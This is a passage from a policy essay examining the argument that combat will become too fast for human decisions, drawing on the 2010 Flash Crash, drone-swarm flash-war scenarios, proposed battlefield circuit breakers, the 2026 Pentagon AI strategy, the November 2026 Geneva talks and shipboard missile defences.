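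The pause was a safeguard built into the CME's system, and it triggered when the next trades would have moved the E-mini's price by more than 6 index points. For five seconds traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trade could take place. The market then reopened with an auction like the one that starts each trading day. For those few seconds, trading in the E-mini worked much like the batch auctions that Budish and colleagues want markets to run all day.

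The price then recovered even as the program sold the remaining 40,000 or so of its 75,000 contracts within six minutes, so the size of the sale alone cannot explain the plunge. The regulators thought prices might have been moving too fast for long-term buyers and arbitrageurs, who were "either unable or unwilling" to buy enough. The recovery began with the pause, but a single event cannot prove that the pause brought these buyers back.

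Some individual shares fell further. Many small investors had left stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell once a share falls to a given price, and these reached a market with hardly any buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of 2:40. The exchanges agreed that evening to cancel these trades but not those with smaller price moves, so anyone who had sold at, say, 30 per cent below the earlier price took the loss.

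### What the fast traders were responsible for

In a survey of US retail financial advisers the following month, which Kirilenko and colleagues cite in a presentation, more than 80 per cent blamed computer systems and high-frequency trading, though the evidence supports a weaker claim about their role.

Kirilenko and colleagues sorted more than 15,000 trading accounts by how they behaved on the days around the crash. They classed 16 of them as high-frequency traders, because these accounts traded more often than any other intermediaries and kept their holdings small. As a group the 16 never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the slower market makers never held more than 1,500. Neither group could have absorbed a sale of 75,000 contracts. Kyle concludes in his slides that the fast traders' holdings were too small either to cause the crash or to prevent it.

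To test whether the fast traders changed their behaviour during the plunge, the researchers measured second by second how the group's holdings moved with the price, both then and on the three days before the crash. The pattern hardly changed for the fast traders, but it did for the slower market makers.

Their usual behaviour was harmful in the circumstances. Before the crash, the 16 accounts made 34 per cent of all sales that took up a waiting offer to buy, but 55 per cent of the last such sales before the price dropped, as one would expect of traders who snipe. They traded similarly on 6 May, and shortly before the pause they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts as the price fell sharply. In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that fast traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it".

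The data behind these findings contain only completed trades, so they cannot show traders withdrawing offers, and they cover the E-mini but none of the 300 securities with absurd prices. All four researchers had also worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors. Even so, their account is far better supported than the popular one, which has spread into the military debate. In *Preventing a flash war*, published in 2025 by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania, Brown, Gould and Hamilton write that the regulators found trading algorithms to be the "primary drivers" of the crash. The paper also says that the Dow fell by over 9 per cent in five minutes, but the index was already down 3.9 per cent at 2:40, according to CFTC and SEC slides from May 2010, so the plunge was a little over 5 percentage points.

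The more accurate account is in some ways more worrying, because the selling program followed its owner's instructions and the fast traders traded as they did every day. The crash didn't require a bug, and someone who tested each program alone might have found nothing wrong with it.

### Halts for single shares

A circuit breaker is a rule or device that automatically halts activity at a set limit. The New York Stock Exchange had adopted one for the whole market after the crash of October 1987, but it was tied to the broad indices, and the events of 6 May did not trigger it. The CME's pause applied to the E-mini but not to the underlying shares, many of which kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover.

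Regulators and exchanges responded with circuit breakers for individual shares. If a share's price moves too far too quickly, trading in that share stops for a while and the rest of the market carries on. This gives investors time to notice that a sound company has become very cheap, and it keeps stop-loss orders from executing at whatever price is available. London had similar halts by 2011, each followed by an auction (Brugler and Linton, 2014, *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange*). The CME has also widened its own pauses, so a sudden move in a leading share-index future now stops trading in the whole group of related futures and their options for a few seconds (CME Group, *Velocity Logic*).

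It is hard to say how well the halts have worked. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, reported that the safeguards had improved but that small crashes and interventions still happened daily, and that people still disagreed about whether the halts could prevent another large crash. The daily interventions do not show what prices would have done without the halts, and some halts may stop moves that would have reversed anyway. Breakers for shares also do not protect other markets. The market for US government debt had a flash event on 15 October 2014, and Kirilenko and colleagues suggest that such events may be part of a "new normal".

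The halts do show one way to lengthen a deadline. A narrow automatic rule stopped trading until slower participants could catch up, so the exchange did not need a person who could react within milliseconds. Like the airbag, this is protective automation, since nobody could have approved the pause in time.

### The flash-war argument

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, drew a lesson for war from the crash in Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018). He argued that militaries want faster reactions for the same reason traders do, and that their machines could also trigger reactions in each other. Regulators can halt trading in a share when its price moves too quickly. Battlefields have no such failsafe, and a flash war would do far more harm than a flash crash.

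Altmann and Sauer give the most concrete version, which involves two swarms (groups of armed drones that coordinate among themselves). It runs roughly as follows.

1. In a severe crisis, two countries keep their swarms close together. A missile from one could reach the other within seconds.
2. A swarm that waited for human approval could lose its weapons before it used them. Each country therefore lets its software respond to signs of attack by itself.
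3. One swarm detects an attack that is not happening. The software may have taken the glint of the sun for a rocket flame, misread a sudden movement by the other side, or simply contain a bug.
4. It fires in what it treats as self-defence.
5. The other swarm now detects a real attack and fires back.
6. The fighting spreads before people on either side understand how it began.

Neither country could rehearse this, because neither has the other's software. Each can test its swarm against guesses about the other's, but steps 3 to 6 depend on how the two real programs respond to each other.

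Large swarms make the third step more likely. Suppose a drone's sensors report a false attack once in 10,000 hours. If 1,000 drones face each other, there will be a false report about once every 10 hours. A swarm could wait until several drones agree, but waiting takes time, and the same glint may fool all the drones on one side. Airbag controllers face the same trade-off, but a drone that responds to a false alarm can also trigger a response from the other side.

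The deadline in this scenario depends partly on how far a missile has to travel, which the two countries can control. A missile travelling at 1 kilometre a second crosses 5 kilometres in 5 seconds but takes 5 minutes to cross 300. If both countries kept their swarms 300 kilometres apart, a person might have time to look at the evidence. Altmann and Sauer consider an agreement between the major powers to limit or rule out such encounters, but they doubt that any country with these weapons would accept the loss of military capability.

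One country might also lengthen its own deadline, as Schelling recommended, by making the loss of a swarm easier to bear. Altmann and Sauer describe future swarms as cheap, disposable and uncrewed, which they consider dangerous because leaders may attack more readily when no soldiers are at risk. But disposability also weakens the second step. A government that can replace its drones next month has much less reason to let them fire first on doubtful evidence than one that would lose an aircraft carrier.

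### When escalation feeds itself

Two automated systems escalate when each attack provokes more than one attack in reply, on average. Suppose each round of replies takes two seconds. If each attack provokes half an attack on average, a false alarm that leads to one attack will produce about two in total (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), and the fighting will die out however fast the machines are. If each attack provokes two, the number of attacks per round doubles every two seconds and passes 1,000 after 20 seconds. A person who needs a minute to intervene would do so 30 rounds after the start.

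Faster machines therefore allow more rounds before anyone can intervene, but *r* determines whether the fighting grows. Programmers have some influence over *r*, since they could tell a swarm to scatter when it detects an attack, or to reply with less force than it received. A swarm with such rules would probably lose more drones to a real attack, so a military that adopted the rules would give up some fighting power for safety.

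Physical limits also constrain escalation. A swarm of 1,000 drones has nothing left to fire after ten doublings. To turn the exchange into a war, people have to move ships, load aircraft and call up troops, which takes hours or days. Schelling's view that accidents do not start wars by themselves still seems right for most of what swarms could do. The more likely danger is a flash skirmish, in which the machines destroy each other within a minute and two frightened governments must then decide how to respond. The decision would be harder if the swarms had hit a city, or the radars and command posts that give warning of a nuclear attack.

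Altmann and Sauer support their scenario with a second case of runaway algorithms, in which speed played no part. In April 2011, two Amazon sellers were using programs that set prices in response to each other. The price of an out-of-print biology textbook climbed to $23.7 million before one of the sellers stepped in, though no one bought the book. The case supports Altmann and Sauer's point that two simple programs can produce a result neither owner wants. But the price rose over weeks, so the sellers had plenty of time to stop it, and apparently neither was supervising the programs.

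### Wargames and the historical record

None of these works reports a real flash war. The evidence that fast machines would escalate a conflict by accident comes from markets, from theory and from wargames, in which people play out a fictional conflict under set rules.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute that does much of its work for the military, describes the most relevant wargame. The players fought a conventional conflict with crewed, uncrewed and autonomous systems, and could choose how much autonomy to give their machines. RAND reports that the speed of the autonomous systems "did lead to inadvertent escalation".

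The game also suggests why players might hand over control even when doing so is dangerous. They changed the autonomy settings to signal resolve and commitment. As with mobilisation in 1914, a rival could mistake such a signal for preparation to attack. A country that puts its weapons on automatic to show that it is serious also leaves everyone less time to decide during the crisis. The researchers expected machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

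RAND describes the work as exploratory. One game cannot show how likely escalation is, and there was no control group to show how often slower systems escalate in the same crisis. The players also chose their own settings, so the effect of speed is hard to separate from that of the boldness that led them to choose it. Nobody dies in a game, which may make players more willing to take risks or less careful.

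Later exercises have addressed different questions. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, adapted a commercial tabletop game to compare how well remotely operated and fully autonomous vehicles would fight in small ground battles between American and Russian forces. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports a series of crisis games from early 2023 in which the players each had at least ten years' experience in national security. The organisers used a randomised design, which RAND's 2020 game lacked, but they varied how much players knew about a rival's use of AI. A direct test of the flash-war argument would run the same crisis many times and change only the time between an event and the machine's response.

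### How far the comparison with a market holds

The CME could stop the E-mini without the traders' consent because every trade had to go through its computer. No trader lost anything by waiting, since no rival could trade during the pause either. In the two-player example, the CME would be a referee who moves both players to Slow at the same moment, but two armies have no such referee. Altmann and Sauer write that a stock exchange has an authority over it to enforce shared rules, "unlike in international politics".

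The exchange also provides a common clock and decides the order of events, so the pause began at 2:45:28 and ended at 2:45:33 for everyone. Opposing forces have their own clocks and sensors, and jamming may confuse both. If one side's weapons stop a second before the other's, that side is exposed for a second. This would hardly matter on a slow battlefield, but in a flash war a second may be enough to lose the swarm. The pause is therefore riskier in the fast conflicts where it is needed.

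Much of the damage in a market is reversible. The price of the E-mini had nearly recovered after 36 minutes, and the exchanges could cancel the worst of the share trades. If a government sinks a ship, the crew's deaths are permanent, even if it apologises and pays compensation.

Markets also have outside investors who gain by stopping a crash. A lower price makes a share more attractive to anyone who believes in the company, so a plunge tends to bring in buyers if they have time to act. Nothing stops violence as reliably. An attack may frighten both governments into stopping, but it may also make stopping politically impossible for either of them.

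The comparison with the flash crash overstates the danger of a flash war in one respect. Trading programs interact constantly, so even very rare kinds of interaction eventually occur, whereas opposing swarms would seldom come within range of each other outside a crisis. Brown, Gould and Hamilton overlook this difference when they argue that if a crash can happen in a tightly regulated market, a flash war could happen even faster on a battlefield. But because encounters would be rare, militaries would have almost no small mishaps to learn from, while traders have thousands.

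### A circuit breaker for the battlefield

Of the three authors, Brown commands a US Army infantry battalion, Gould was a quantitative analyst at an investment firm, and Hamilton has been a soldier and a bond trader. They doubt that keeping a person in the loop would be enough. If a system warns that Russian tanks are crossing into Poland or Lithuania and gives the commander a few minutes to pick from a list of responses, he will probably have no time to check the warning and will trust the machine. Even a careful commander controls only his own side, so he cannot stop an exchange by himself.

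They therefore propose a circuit breaker that works on all sides at once. Countries would agree on an "escalation metric", a number that rises as more combatants join a conflict, the fighting spreads to new fronts and the sides use more kinds of weapon. A treaty would require every military AI system to contain the breaker. If the metric rose too quickly, all autonomous weapons and decision-support systems would pause or scale back their attacks, while surveillance continued so that commanders could see what was happening. The proposal cites the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as a precedent for this kind of international cooperation.

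They also admit the main difficulty. In a market, the exchange triggers the circuit breaker rather than the traders, but combat has no central control. They write that this makes traditional circuit breakers "impractical and ineffective" in war. The treaty is meant to fill the gap, but someone would still have to calculate the metric from reports that both sides have reason to distort, and get weapons that are under attack to comply.

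Verification would be harder than it is for chemical weapons. Inspectors can look for stocks of a chemical, but an autonomous drone may look exactly like a remotely controlled one. Altmann and Sauer point out that autonomy could be a box that an operator ticks on a screen, and that a country could change the software back within minutes of an inspection. They suggest putting tamper-resistant recorders in the weapons so that investigators could establish afterwards whether a person had selected and attacked the target. Such records might deter cheating, but they could not stop an exchange of attacks already under way.

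A pause may also reward the side that moves first. If an attacker seizes an island within an hour and the breaker then freezes the fighting for a day, the attacker can use that day to dig in. The paper accepts that a breaker could help aggressors who stay below the threshold, but replies that the metric could include subtler forms of aggression and let defenders respond in proportion. It also accepts that defenders may lose some battles in order to avoid a wider war. A country that expects to be the defender will find it hard to sign such a treaty. In Schelling's terms, a badly designed breaker puts a premium on haste, because each side wants to make its gains before the pause.

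The proposed metric would also respond too slowly, a problem the paper does not discuss. The number of combatants and fronts changes over hours and days, while the swarms in Altmann and Sauer's scenario fight for seconds, so the flash war would be over before the metric changed. A circuit breaker for swarms would have to track something much faster, such as the number of shots fired in the last second.

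This suggests a more modest design, in which a weapon counts its shots and stops after a number set by its owner until a person approves more. The limit would cap the damage from a false alarm and lower *r*, at the risk that the weapon stops firing during a real attack. A country could set the limit high for defence against incoming missiles and low for attacks on crewed ships. The limit would be less powerful than the CME's pause because it restrains only one side, but a country could adopt it immediately, without a treaty or a rival's cooperation.

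### Whether commanders would give up control

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) doubts that militaries will rush into this danger. He writes about nuclear systems, but part of his reasoning applies more widely. Militaries want their weapons to work, and a weapon that might start a war by accident does not work well. They test new systems strictly, and the difficulty of testing AI is one of the main obstacles to the US military adopting it. Leaders also dislike limiting their own options when a conflict could escalate. Altmann and Sauer concede that the risk of autonomous weapons attacking their own side at high speed gives armed forces a reason to keep people involved.

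This is a good reason to think that no sensible general would let an untested program run a swarm unsupervised. It gives less reason to rule out harmful interactions between systems that each passed their tests. Waddell & Reed presumably also wanted its selling program to work, and that didn't prevent the crash. Horowitz himself expects that soon after a technology appears, there will be periods when people overestimate how well it works and stop looking for errors. Later they may trust it too little. Commanders may therefore be least cautious when the systems are new and least reliable.

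Competition can also weaken a commander's wish to keep control. Bob Work of the Pentagon said in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal authority to machines only for things "that go faster than human reaction time". He added that a rival might be more willing to delegate, and that the United States would then have to decide how best to compete. On that view, how long commanders keep control depends partly on what their rivals do.

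Horowitz's other reply is that automation can give people more time. A faster algorithm for spotting missile launches could "buy back time for the decision-maker". Suppose a missile takes 10 minutes to arrive, a team of analysts needs 4 minutes to confirm the launch, and any response takes 2 minutes to carry out. The leader has 4 minutes to decide, or 7 if software confirms the launch in 1 minute. Horowitz's distinction in *When Speed Kills* allows for this kind of case, where a machine gets faster while a person keeps control.

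The extra minutes help only if the warning is right and the leader can use them to decide. Software that learns to recognise an attack must train largely on simulated ones, since there have been so few real cases, and Horowitz warns that this makes errors more likely. A government might also use the time it saves for something else, such as moving its forces closer to the enemy, and end up with as short a deadline as before. Militaries have only begun to build modern AI into their nuclear systems, and Horowitz thinks there is not yet enough evidence for even a weak empirical claim about how it will affect stability.

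## The forecast of a "battlefield singularity"

In the flash-war scenario, combat accidentally becomes too fast for people to control. A broader forecast is that combat will become too fast for human decisions even if every machine works as its owner intended. Some Chinese military writers call the point at which this happens a battlefield "singularity", and two American writers call the result hyperwar. If they are right, the argument from speed applies to most of a war and not just to a few weapons, because an army whose officers approved each attack would lose to one that attacked without waiting for approval.

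### Who made the forecast, and on what evidence

The idea predates the current AI boom. Extrapolating from systems still in development, Adams (2001) warned in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, published in the US Army War College's journal, that military systems would be too fast, too small and too numerous for people to direct, and would create an environment too complex for them. Speed is only one of these four reasons. A thousand slow drones would also be too many to steer by hand, but one officer could approve a plan for all of them and leave the steering to software.

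The phrase "battlefield singularity" reached English readers through *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017), a study of Chinese military thinking from Scharre's think tank. Kania used openly available Chinese-language documents about the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. She found that "certain PLA thinkers" expected combat to eventually become too fast for human cognition to keep up. She thought the PLA might be less averse than the US military to taking people out of the loop to gain an advantage. But she also wrote that it recognised the importance of people and machines working together, and was probably worried about whether it could control autonomous systems.

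People who repeat the forecast tend to omit that it came from some of the PLA's thinkers and that Kania does not present it as official doctrine. The forecast is evidence of what those thinkers expected, which is useful for judging how China might act, but it is weak evidence of how fast combat will become.

The American version came from John Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, head of the AI company SparkCognition. Their 2017 article "On Hyperwar" portrays future combat through what C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017) calls "vivid vignettes". In later writing, they expected humans to make very few decisions in the vast majority of war's processes. Vignettes can show what a very fast war might look like, but not how likely one is. Husain also had a commercial interest in persuading armies that they needed AI.

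The two men describe hyperwar in terms of the OODA loop, a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that American officers use to think about combat. SMA (2021), a Pentagon programme that hosted them as speakers, summarised their view that the time needed to complete the loop was increasingly likely to fall to almost nothing. In theory, the side that completes the loop first keeps changing the situation before the other side can respond. The advantage therefore depends on speed relative to the enemy. If both sides took twice as long, neither would fall behind, so a deadline that comes only from the enemy's loop is endogenous.

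Other military writers doubted that humans would become obsolete in war. Herr (2015), in *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?*, replied to an earlier round of such forecasts that reports of man's obsolescence "have been exaggerated". *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, an article from the Marine Corps University, contrasts hyperwar with the Marines' doctrine that a military decision "is not merely a mathematical computation". The doctrine holds that a commander also needs to recognise what kind of problem he faces and devise a practical solution. This is a belief about command rather than a measurement of it, and better software may make it less convincing. But it does distinguish computation, the part of a decision that a faster computer most obviously shortens, from the rest.

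### Work's question

Bob Work asked how the United States should respond to a rival whose machines make decisions faster but make them badly. This is a harder problem than whether machines will decide faster than people.

An example with invented numbers shows why this is difficult. A and B each have one launcher and one missile. A's machine fires after 2 seconds and picks the right target 60 per cent of the time. B's crew needs 30 seconds and is right 95 per cent of the time. In 100 such fights, A destroys B 60 times. B's crew fires in the other 40 and destroys A in 38 of them. A wins more often because the advantage of firing first outweighs its lower accuracy.

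B's obvious response is to buy the same machine. Both sides then fire at the same moment, and B destroys A 60 times instead of 38. But A still destroys B 60 times, so B is no safer.

B could instead exploit the poor decisions of A's machine. Suppose B puts out two decoys that the machine cannot tell from the real launcher. The machine now hits the launcher a third as often, or 20 times in 100. B's crew, still taking 30 seconds, survives to fire in 80 fights and wins 76 of them. This works only while A is short of missiles. If A can fire three within a few seconds, it can attack the launcher and both decoys, and the decoys then help B only if they are much cheaper than missiles.

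A machine that acts fast but decides badly is most dangerous when the first shot settles the fight. An army can make the first shot less decisive by hiding, spreading out or keeping forces in reserve, which is Schelling's remedy on a smaller scale. These measures will sometimes be too expensive, and in those cases there is no comfortable answer to Work's question.

### How a forecast becomes a reason to automate

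Each country's writers point to the other's plans. Kania reports that careful analysis of American military initiatives influenced the PLA's early thinking about AI. The PLA saw the US military as a powerful adversary and a standard of comparison, and feared a "generational gap" between their capabilities. In his preface to her report, Scharre notes that American leaders had already signalled that AI was a major part of their plan to restore US military dominance.

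Kania urged the US military to recognise the PLA as a true peer competitor and called for a long-term national strategy with adequate research funding, though she also wanted the United States to explore ways to reduce the risks to stability. Allen and Husain (2021), in *AI Will Change War*, used the prospect of hyperwar to urge American forces to keep their competitive edge by adopting "safer, more explainable" AI. Americans were now supporting their plans with Chinese forecasts that earlier American plans had influenced.

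The stag hunt from the two-player example shows how a forecast alone can set off a race. In that game, A does better by staying slow if it thinks the probability that B will stay slow is above one half. Suppose A first estimates that probability at 0.6. Staying slow is then worth 1.8 and going fast 1.6, so A keeps its human approvers. Then an analyst at A translates a few articles by B's officers, and A lowers its estimate to 0.4. Staying slow is now worth 1.2 and going fast 1.4, so A automates, although B has built nothing. B's analysts see this and lower their own estimate of A, so B automates too. Each side's forecast has come true, and each can reasonably say that it foresaw the danger.

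It is harder to establish whether any of this has happened. The documents show that planners in each country read the other's work, but not that either country would have bought fewer autonomous weapons if they had not. Armies also automate to protect soldiers and reduce staffing.

Kania herself later criticised the description of this competition as an "arms race", arguing that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon. Her point matters for the game because much military AI, such as software that predicts when a truck will need a new gearbox, has no effect on a rival's deadline. A government that treats a rival's whole AI budget as preparation for machine-speed combat will underestimate the chance that the rival stays slow, and may start a race it wanted to avoid.

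### A simulated race

Wilmes (2023) simulated this kind of competition in *Modelling a Race for Autonomy*, a master's thesis written at Delft University of Technology with supervision from the Dutch research organisation TNO. She built a system dynamics model, a set of equations in which quantities such as budgets and stocks of weapons feed back into each other over time. It follows two fictitious nations for 30 years. One is richer, starts with better technology and holds itself to higher ethical standards. The other has a faster-growing economy and fewer scruples about human control. Wilmes ran the model with many combinations of starting conditions and picked out the runs that ended in arms races.

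The weaker nation usually tried to close the gap with better autonomous systems rather than more of them, which led to a race in quality. It won most of the races. When Wilmes capped the level of autonomy that both nations could use, the number of races did not fall significantly. The nations could no longer compete in quality, so they accumulated more machines. The stronger nation did worse under the cap and lost even in runs without a race.

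Restricting the rival's access to money, components and skilled researchers worked better for the stronger nation. With these restrictions, the stronger nation won most runs even when the weaker nation struck back, except when the stronger nation demanded "too much" human control of its own weapons. Wilmes also found fewer races when both nations reacted less strongly to each other's build-ups, and she suggests that a third party might help by easing tensions.

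A simple calculation shows why reactivity should matter so much. Suppose one country increases its spending by 10 billion, and each country then responds to the other's latest increase with one 1.2 times as large. The responses are 12 billion, 14.4 billion, 17.3 billion and so on, reaching about 62 billion by the tenth. If each response is instead 0.8 times as large as the last increase, the responses shrink, and all the increases together never exceed 50 billion. The same arithmetic applies to the escalating swarms, except that their rounds take two seconds instead of a budget year.

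The thesis models the race to acquire autonomous weapons but leaves out active conflict and trade between the nations, so it cannot show whether those weapons would speed up a battle. Wilmes used wide ranges of values because the nations are invented, so her results show what can follow from her assumptions, not how often it would happen between real countries. The finding about caps is still a useful warning for treaty drafters, because a rule that limits each drone's autonomy may leave armies with a reason to buy more drones.

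### What machines can and cannot speed up

Common Dreams' *Robot Generals* (2020) reports that US strategists argue intelligent machines are becoming essential at senior command levels. In their scenarios, battles that once took days or weeks could take hours or even minutes. For that to happen, software would have to shorten nearly everything in a battle, not just decision-making.

A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 12 minutes to reach a target 20 kilometres away. If an officer needs 1 minute to approve the attack and software needs 1 second, automating the approval cuts the total from 13 minutes to just over 12. An artillery shell covers the same distance in roughly a minute, so the same change cuts the total by nearly half. Human approval takes up a larger share of the total time when the weapon is faster or the target is closer. The forecast is therefore most plausible for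 the last seconds of an engagement, when a weapon is already on its way.

Larger operations depend more on movement and supply. If a brigade spends 3 days of a 30-day advance on planning and decisions, software that eliminated those 3 days would still leave 27 days of driving, fighting, repairs and waiting for fuel. Software could save some of those days too, for example by sending fuel to the right place, but trucks would still have to deliver it. The war that Americans and Chinese most often plan for resembles Schelling's islands, since the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. Missiles can cross it in minutes, but an invasion force would have to load its ships and sail. Political leaders also decide whether to start or end such a war, and they can take days to do so unless they have made arrangements that prevent it.

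Faster attacks can even slow a battle down. In Ukraine, both armies watch the front with drones and can now often strike what they see within minutes. Troops have responded by moving in small groups, under cover or in bad weather, and by keeping tanks hidden for long periods, and the front has often moved very slowly.

Ukraine's attack on Russian bomber bases on 1 June 2025 ended quickly after a very slow build-up. Ukrainian agents smuggled drones into Russia in trucks and launched them close to the airfields. President Zelensky said the operation used 117 drones and took more than a year and a half to prepare. According to Ukraine's security service, some of the drones switched to AI and followed a planned route when they lost their signal. Because the aircraft were parked, the drones did not need AI to react faster than their targets.

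Jamming has driven much of the automation of small drones in that war. Both sides jam the radio signals between drones and their pilots, and a pilot whose screen goes blank 300 metres from a tank cannot finish the attack, however quickly he thinks. Some drones therefore carry software that tracks a target after the pilot has chosen it and flies the last stretch without him. The second premise of the argument from speed, that a person would take too long, does not apply here, because the pilot decides in time and then loses contact.

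Both armies also cope with jamming without relying on autonomy, by flying drones that unreel a thin optical fibre behind them. The fibre carries the pilot's commands and cannot be jammed by radio. It adds weight, limits the range and can snag or break, so it does not suit every mission. But it keeps a person in control until impact, even under some of the heaviest jamming any army has faced.

AI that proposes targets is needed mostly to get through more material. The strategists in Common Dreams cite both the growth of sensor data and the speed of war, which call for different solutions. If cameras produce more footage than analysts can watch, software can pick out the interesting parts and leave the decision to a person. In the Gaza war that began in 2023, the Israeli army used a system called the Gospel to suggest buildings to attack. Buildings don't move, so the pressure came from commanders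 who wanted more targets sooner.

Some targets do have to be hit quickly. A mobile gun may drive off two minutes after firing, so an army that wants to hit it has to find it, decide and shoot within that time. The gun's crew creates this deadline by moving, without any AI. Automation is a natural way to meet it, though an army can also shorten the other steps, for instance by keeping its own guns loaded and closer to the front.

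A drone that can follow a tank through jamming needs only some further programming to choose the tank as well, and an army that bought it because it keeps working without a signal might later use it to save time. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* cites Reuters on concerns about weapons with autonomous capabilities in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, and notes that the degree of human oversight varies. So far the strongest argument for such weapons in Ukraine has been that they still work when the pilot loses contact. This is a good reason for some autonomy, but it does not show that combat has become too fast for human thought.

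### "Speed wins" in the Pentagon's 2026 strategy

The US defence department, also officially called the Department of War (2026), set out its AI strategy in a memorandum of 9 January. Pete Hegseth, the secretary, writes that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins". He orders the whole department to become an "AI-first" force and starts seven projects to set the pace. One, Swarm Forge, is to test new ways of fighting with and against AI. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents for managing battles and supporting decisions, from planning a campaign to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to attacking it.

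The speed Hegseth has in mind is mostly speed of adoption. He wants the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and a project called Open Arsenal is meant to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Each of the seven projects must report how quickly it deploys its systems and completes its operational cycles. The memorandum does not order people to be taken out of the loop, but it includes attacks among the tasks for AI agents and leaves open how much a person would still decide.

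Speed of adoption is different from tempo of battle, though the two are easy to confuse. A department could install a new model every month and still have an officer approve every shot, or it could leave the same automatic gun unchanged for 20 years. But fast adoption can indirectly weaken human control. If a model reaches officers within 30 days of its public release, nobody has had much time to learn where it fails, so the officers are poorly placed to overrule it.

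The public part of the strategy bases the need for speed on the existence of a race. It names no event to which American forces must respond and no time T by which they must do so, so it does not supply the first premise of the argument from speed. If a rival's progress sets the deadline, the deadline is a product of the race itself, and the United States helps to set it for others. An order to push out updates "faster than the enemy can adapt" is unlikely to reassure a Chinese planner who already feared a generational gap.

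Hegseth also writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He doesn't define alignment, which usually means how far an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. He lists test and evaluation among the areas where the department must remove "blockers", and creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by law. This weakens Horowitz's reassurance that militaries test new systems strictly. It is unclear from the memorandum how much testing the department will drop, but the direction resembles that of the trading firms, which lost time in the race with each extra check.

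### The Geneva talks of November 2026

If neither country dares to slow down alone, a treaty could in principle slow both. The main forum for such a treaty is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its members make decisions by consensus and have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade.

Until 2026, a group of governmental experts had the job of drafting "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair reports in a United Nations transcript. The convention's Seventh Review Conference, which had to decide what came next, ended in the early hours of 21 November.

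Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. This goes further than drafting elements of an instrument but stops short of negotiating a treaty. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that the members settled on "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate".

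About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding treaty was still open. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity, pointing out that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed negotiations the month before. Both descriptions are fair, since the members have agreed to write a text but haven't agreed to make it binding.

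Even the treaty that the Red Cross wants would only partly address tempo. Anews reports that it would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict the rest. The restricted group could include drones that attack other drones, ships or radars, which are the weapons most likely to react to each other within seconds. To give people more time to decide, the restrictions would have to cover such things as where swarms may operate, how close they may come to a rival's forces and how many shots they may fire before a person approves more. Negotiators would also have to limit the number of weapons if Wilmes is right that caps on autonomy push countries towards larger stocks.

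Brazil's ambassador complained in Geneva that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. Hegseth wants the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, while the experts have two years to write their text. The members must then agree by consensus again, so any one of the three countries that opposed binding rules in November could block them.

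## Ship defence against incoming missiles

The forecast of machine-speed combat is most plausible for the last seconds before a weapon hits, a problem warships have faced for more than 40 years. A missile that skims the waves may not appear on a ship's radar until half a minute before impact, so crews let some defences fire without human approval. This is the strongest military case for the argument from speed, because the time available can be calculated and the crew cannot extend it.

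### How the defences work

Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun, meant for missiles that have got past a ship's other defences. The US Navy first installed it in 1980, on the aircraft carrier Coral Sea. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), a fact file on the gun, it carries out every step by itself:

1. The radar searches around the ship and detects an object.
2. The computer evaluates the object to decide whether it is a threat.
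3. The gun tracks the object and fires, at 4,500 rounds a minute.
4. The system checks whether it has destroyed the target.

At that rate, a full magazine of 1,550 rounds lasts about 21 seconds.

Aegis covers a much larger area. It connects a powerful radar to the ship's computers and long-range interceptor missiles, and it can track more than 100 targets at once. Normally, according to the Naval Sea Systems Command, an operator selects the weapon and the software calculates when and where to intercept. But Aegis can also fire automatically. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) groups it with Phalanx and the army's Patriot system as weapons that can, under defined conditions, select and engage targets without a person firing each shot.

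The crew defines those conditions in advance. The Department of Defense's *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a specification for warship manuals, refers to "doctrine" that people enter into the combat system by hand to select its automated reactions. In a hypothetical case, the crew might set the system to fire at anything that approaches from the north below 50 metres and faster than 250 metres a second without giving a friendly identification signal. The captain also writes battle orders. Navy course slides in the Federation of American Scientists' *Battle Orders* advise captains to use these to set the engagement criteria and how freely the officer on watch may release weapons. The crew can watch and veto once the automatic mode is on, but the most important decision is the captain's earlier one to approve the rule and have someone switch it on.

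### How much time a ship has

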